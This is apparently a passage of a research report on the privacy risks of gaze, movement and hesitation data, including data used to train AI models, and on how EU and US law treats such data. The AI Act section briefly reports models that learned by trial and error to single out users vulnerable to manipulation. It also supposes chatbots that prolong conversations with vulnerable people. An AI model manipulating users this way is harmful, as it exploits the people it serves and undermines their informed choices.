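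The evidence for headsets is also uneven. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of movement data from virtual-reality and similar headsets, including eye, head and hand movements. Of the 62 papers that tried to extract private information, 49 tried to recognize people. Only eight looked at health or physiology, and three at behaviour, intentions or preferences. According to the review, a recording made for one purpose is easy to reuse because a researcher who has trained a model to recognize people can often train it to predict their gender by changing only the labels.

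### Identifying people by how they move

The strongest evidence from ordinary use comes from Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which players slice moving blocks in time with music. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used recordings that 55,541 players had uploaded to a public leaderboard. The recordings held the position and orientation of the head and both hands, but not gaze. After training on five minutes of movement per person, a model picked the right player out of the whole group 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of new movement, and 73.20% from ten seconds.

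The new movement data came from separate sessions, so the model could not identify people just by where they stood in a room that day. Earlier laboratory studies had identified people in groups of 16 to 511, where differences in height can be enough to tell people apart. Nair and colleagues found that identifying people in a group as large as theirs required differences in how they move.

The study's comparison of its result to fingerprint recognition goes too far. The right player was always among the candidates, whereas someone trying to identify a stranger often can't be sure of that. Everyone was also playing Beat Saber, and the model used information about the blocks they were aiming at. The study therefore doesn't show that a company could recognize a player in a virtual meeting.

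The largest gaze test, *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024), used recordings of 9,202 people following a jumping dot in a headset under controlled conditions. All three researchers worked at Meta's research division. To test whether gaze could replace a password, they set the system to accept only one impostor in 50,000 and measured how often it rejected the right person.

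The results depended on which measurements the system had. The visual axis runs from the most sensitive part of the retina to the thing a person is looking at. The optical axis passes through the centres of the eyeball and the pupil. The angle between them varies from person to person, and the headset estimates it when the user first calibrates the eye tracker. The table gives the results for 20 seconds of gaze.

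| Data available | Right person rejected |
|---|---|
| Visual axis, left eye | 99.2% |
| Visual axis, both eyes | 93.1% |
| Difference between the axes, both eyes | 45.6% |
| Both axes, both eyes | 17.7% |
| Both axes, both eyes, with more training and four models combined | 2.4% |

Much of a person's gaze signature therefore seems to come from the anatomy of their eyes. An app that receives only gaze direction gets roughly the data in the second row, while the headset can hold all the data in the last row.

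Gaze direction is less anonymous than it appears in the second row, because a one-in-50,000 standard is very strict. When Lohr and colleagues relaxed the standard until false matches and missed matches were equally common, each error rate was 3.7%. That would usually be enough to tell members of a household apart, but a search among a million users would produce about 37,000 false matches. The team roughly estimates that even its best model would identify people no better than chance in a group of 148,000 or more.

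Typing rhythm and mouse movements can also distinguish people, so a developer can't make a detailed log anonymous just by deleting the names.

### Why consent offers little protection

A reader with dyslexia can leave a question about it blank on a form, but can't keep signs of it out of a gaze recording. People can look away from a picture on purpose, but keeping this up is tiring. They often don't notice where their eyes have gone, as the experiment with the orange circle showed.

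The Beat Saber players consented about as clearly as users ever do. They installed an extension whose purpose was to publish their games, and accepted a privacy policy that allowed data analysis. Nair and colleagues describe them as fully aware of what they were sharing, which is fair as regards the movements themselves. But the players could hardly have known that 100 seconds of movement would identify them among more than 50,000 people, since the largest earlier study had only 511 participants.

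Consent is also hard to take back. A company can delete a recording on request, but that does not undo the recording's effect on models already trained on it. For paid workers, refusing consent usually means losing the job. Chang and colleagues recorded Mechanical Turk workers by webcam, with ethical approval and the workers' consent, and have since published the dataset. Before starting, the workers entered their worker ID and answered questions about themselves. If someone later finds a way to detect dyslexia from the data, the workers will not be able to withdraw it from everyone who has a copy.

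### How much less response times reveal

These dangers apply much less to anonymous response times from paid annotators, because each comparison of two answers produces only one response time. Chang and colleagues' website recorded about 900 gaze positions and as many mouse positions in the 90 seconds they required for each topic. The 100 seconds of Beat Saber data that identified a player contained at least 108,000 numbers, because the game recorded 18 measurements at least 60 times a second.

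A response time of 4.2 seconds could belong to almost anyone, and it doesn't show where the person looked. Annotators usually judge texts someone else chose, but users ask chatbots about their own illnesses and marriages, so a long pause over an answer can be revealing even without a camera.

Response times reveal more when a developer can link those from the same person. Several hundred would show how cautious and how fast that person is, both of which vary with age. Removing user identifiers would help protect privacy, but the method of Echenique and colleagues is reliable without them only if annotators are about equally cautious. As a compromise, a developer could give each annotator a random number and replace it after each batch of work. That would be enough for ResponseRank, for example, which needs identifiers only to show which answers in a batch came from the same person.

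Developers can also use gaze while keeping less of it. If they only want to gauge annotators' confidence, software on each annotator's computer could count how often their gaze switches between two images, send only that count and delete the rest of the gaze data.

### What headsets hide from apps

People select a button on Apple's Vision Pro headset by looking at it and pinching their fingers together. The headset processes the images of the eyes itself, and an app receives information about what the user was looking at only when the user pinches. The operating system also draws the highlight on the button the user is looking at, so the app can't use it to follow the user's gaze.

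Google's Android XR allows more, since apps can ask for permission to track the eyes, with separate permissions for coarse and fine tracking. Meta's Quest Pro, which is no longer on sale, kept eye tracking off until the user switched it on, and let apps request the direction of gaze but not images of the eyes. Apple's approach protects people better, because many users will accept a permission request without thinking about what gaze can reveal.

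An app can still measure hesitation under any of these designs by timing how long the user takes to pinch after it displays two options. Apps that place the user in a virtual world also need to track the head, which was one of the three sources of movement in the Beat Saber study.

Gaze data can also leak indirectly. In 2024 researchers disclosed GAZEploit, an attack on Apple's Vision Pro headset. During video calls, the headset showed other people an avatar whose eyes moved with the user's. If the user typed by looking at a virtual keyboard, an observer could work out from the avatar's eyes which keys they had chosen. Apple fixed this with an update that suspends the avatar while the virtual keyboard is in use.

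*EyeSpy* (2026) describes a leak that is harder to close. To save computing power, some headsets draw full detail only where the user is looking. The graphics workload then depends on where the user looks, so an app can infer gaze by measuring performance, without any permission, even when access to the gaze data is restricted.

Adding random noise to the data can help, but the direction of gaze changes little from one moment to the next, so an attacker may be able to filter the noise out. *The Impact of Device Type* warns that standard forms of differential privacy, which add noise to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, are vulnerable when data are correlated in this way. Tests of these defences are often too easy. Of the 50 papers on defences that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 26 tested them only against an attacker who did not know about the defence.

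Most of the defences also assume that people can trust the headset maker. Only three of the 50 papers studied ways to protect people before the sensors record them, such as covering the eye tracker. The maker has the best data and may also be training an AI model, so the main protection against it is legal.

### Which laws apply?

The table gives the likely legal position of a company that trains a model on each signal. The European rules are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA).

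| Rule | Hesitation and dwell time | Gaze |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Covered if linked to a person | Covered if linked to a person, with stricter rules for some uses |
| AI Act, manipulation | Covered only if the resulting system manipulates people and is likely to cause significant harm | Same |
| AI Act, emotions at work and school | Probably not covered | Possibly covered for paid annotators |
| DSA | Covered on large platforms if the design creates serious risks | Same |
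| US state biometric laws | Rarely covered | Covered in some states if used for identification |
| US state neural data laws | Not covered | Probably not covered |

### Data protection in Europe

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, including hesitations, dwell times and glances stored under an account name or worker ID. A company needs a legal basis to train on them, usually consent or a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh. Response times that nobody can trace to a person fall outside the regulation.

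Stricter rules apply to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, and to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. Gaze data falls under these rules if a headset uses it to recognize its owner. If a company trains a reward model on the same recording without trying to identify anyone, the stricter rules generally don't apply, even though the recording would make identification possible.

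Gaze data can count as health data. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads the sensitive categories of personal data broadly. It held in 2022 that they include data that indirectly reveal sexual orientation, such as the name of someone's partner, and in 2024 that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data. A company that uses gaze to detect dyslexia is clearly processing health data. This is less certain if the company only stores recordings in which someone else could detect dyslexia, because a reading pattern is much weaker evidence of dyslexia than a partner's name is of sexual orientation.

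These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They would exempt certain biometric data and data used by AI from the limits on sensitive categories, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus Regulation (EU 2025/0360)*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes an exemption for biometric checks that remain under the user's sole control, which might cover a headset that unlocks by gaze.

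The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization, the replacement of names with codes. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the GDPR still applies unchanged.

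The Council's draft Article 88bis is the change that matters most for training. noyb's *AI*, a statement by a privacy campaign group, argues that the article would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI without asking for consent. This is an opponent's reading, and noyb acknowledges that the draft refers to people's existing right to object. But people who don't know that a company has recorded their hesitation can make little use of that right.

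### Manipulation under the AI Act

The AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. One ban covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or techniques people can't consciously perceive. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, this ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

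A company can break this rule without intending to manipulate anyone, because the ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reaches the same conclusion. This matters for models that discover manipulative tactics by trial and error, like the ones that learned to single out users vulnerable to manipulation. Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, chatbot providers should take measures against such behaviour before release, including safe design and user control.

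The ban applies only when there is significant harm, which rules out most of the experiments on steering. A question timed to a customer's gaze may steer their choice without their noticing, but ordering veal instead of chicken does them little harm. The same technique could break the law if it led people into debt. The ban probably doesn't cover a chatbot that delays one goodbye by a minute or two, but it might cover one that keeps a vulnerable person talking every night.

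The ban also applies to what a system does to people, whatever signal the company trained it on. So under this rule a company can legally reward a model for long dwell times unless the resulting system meets all the conditions.

### Inferring emotions at work

Another ban covers AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies only to inferences from biometric data. BlueSkeye AI's *Hot take* points out that the AI Act defines this term more broadly than the GDPR does, because the data don't have to identify anyone. The law firm Freshfields lists typing patterns, posture and body movements as examples, while the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains that written text doesn't count as biometric data.

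The ban could affect companies that record their annotators' gaze. Freshfields reports that a workplace includes any setting in which someone performs work, which seems to include an annotator's home. Whether the ban applies then depends on whether a preference counts as an emotion. The AI Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction and amusement, so a system that uses gaze to infer how much an annotator enjoyed an answer comes close to what the ban covers. A system that infers which of two answers the annotator considers more accurate seems to infer a judgement instead.

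It is also unclear whether the ban covers inferring intentions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Act defines emotion recognition systems as inferring "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission nevertheless treats the ban as covering intentions, according to Freshfields. A model that predicts from gaze which key an annotator is about to press arguably infers an intention. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

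Response times are much less likely to fall under this ban, because a typing pattern consists of many keystrokes and the delay before a single one is hardly comparable. Inferring that an annotator is tired is permitted, because fatigue doesn't count as an emotion.

Oddly, the ban may cover annotators, who mostly judge texts that others chose, but it does not cover people who discuss their own problems with a chatbot at home.

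### Emotion recognition elsewhere

Outside work and education, emotion recognition systems are legal, but the AI Act classes them as high-risk (European Commission, *Biometrics*). Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the example of a headset that infers attraction from how far the pupils widen. From 2 December 2027, providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks, control the quality of their data and arrange human oversight. That date follows an amendment covered in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

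Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider gives it. Having a person check the results doesn't exempt a system, nor does splitting it into several parts that work together. But a system whose stated purpose is to improve the accuracy of answers may fall outside the category, even if the gaze data it collects would also reveal emotions.

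The AI Act also leaves a gap around training, because it doesn't apply to research and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Suppose a company trains a reward model on volunteers' gaze in a laboratory and uses it to improve a chatbot. The released chatbot receives no gaze data and recognizes no emotions, so the rules on emotion recognition don't apply to it. The GDPR still protects the volunteers, because the AI Act's research exemption doesn't extend to data protection law.

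### Addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to regulating dwell time. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the serious risks they create, including risks to mental health. They must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling, so users can avoid a feed trained on their own hesitations.

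In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke these rules. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The finding is an accusation that TikTok can answer before the Commission rules. The Commission had opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024 over similar concerns about Facebook and Instagram. In August 2024 it legally bound TikTok to its promise to withdraw a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos.

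These cases concern how a design affects its users. A platform can keep training on dwell time if it deals with the risks, and the DSA doesn't require it to find out whether people wanted to watch. The strictest duties also don't apply to smaller companion apps, and a chatbot that doesn't publish its users' content may not count as an online platform.

### Biometric and neural data in the United States

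Illinois has one of the strictest biometric laws in the United States, because it requires written consent and lets individuals sue. The law lists fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the iris, retina, hand and face, but not gaze direction. But a webcam has to find the face before it can estimate gaze, and a court might treat that step as a scan of face geometry. California's definition is wider and includes typing rhythms that contain identifying information, but a few response times would not normally qualify.

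Several states have recently added protection for neural data. California's law, in force since January 2025, covers information from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Hesitation is behaviour, so it is not covered. Gaze probably isn't covered either, because a camera records the movement of the eye rather than the activity of the nerves that control it. Pupil size is a harder case because the autonomic nervous system sets it directly. Meta sells its display glasses with a wristband that reads electrical signals from the muscles, and those signals may fit the definition better.

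The rules differ in other states. Colorado protects neural data only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, to identify someone. Connecticut's definition covers only data from the central nervous system. A company that infers the same state of mind from a brain scan and from a gaze recording could therefore face special restrictions only for the scan.

The MIND Act is a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to study how companies use neural data and related information that can reveal mental states, including eye tracking. The study could lead to new rules, but the bill itself would not stop a company from training on gaze data.

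### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It also addresses other data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states. This broader scope fits the risk better than the state laws do, because the harm to a person whose illness becomes known doesn't depend on which sensor revealed it.

The same approach could extend to hesitation and dwell time, but almost any behaviour reveals something about a person's state of mind. A law that restricted every such inference would also cover a shop assistant's software that detects when a customer has stopped scrolling, so legislators would have to decide which inferences to restrict and for what purposes. The recommendation is not binding, so it imposes no duties on companies unless governments turn it into law.
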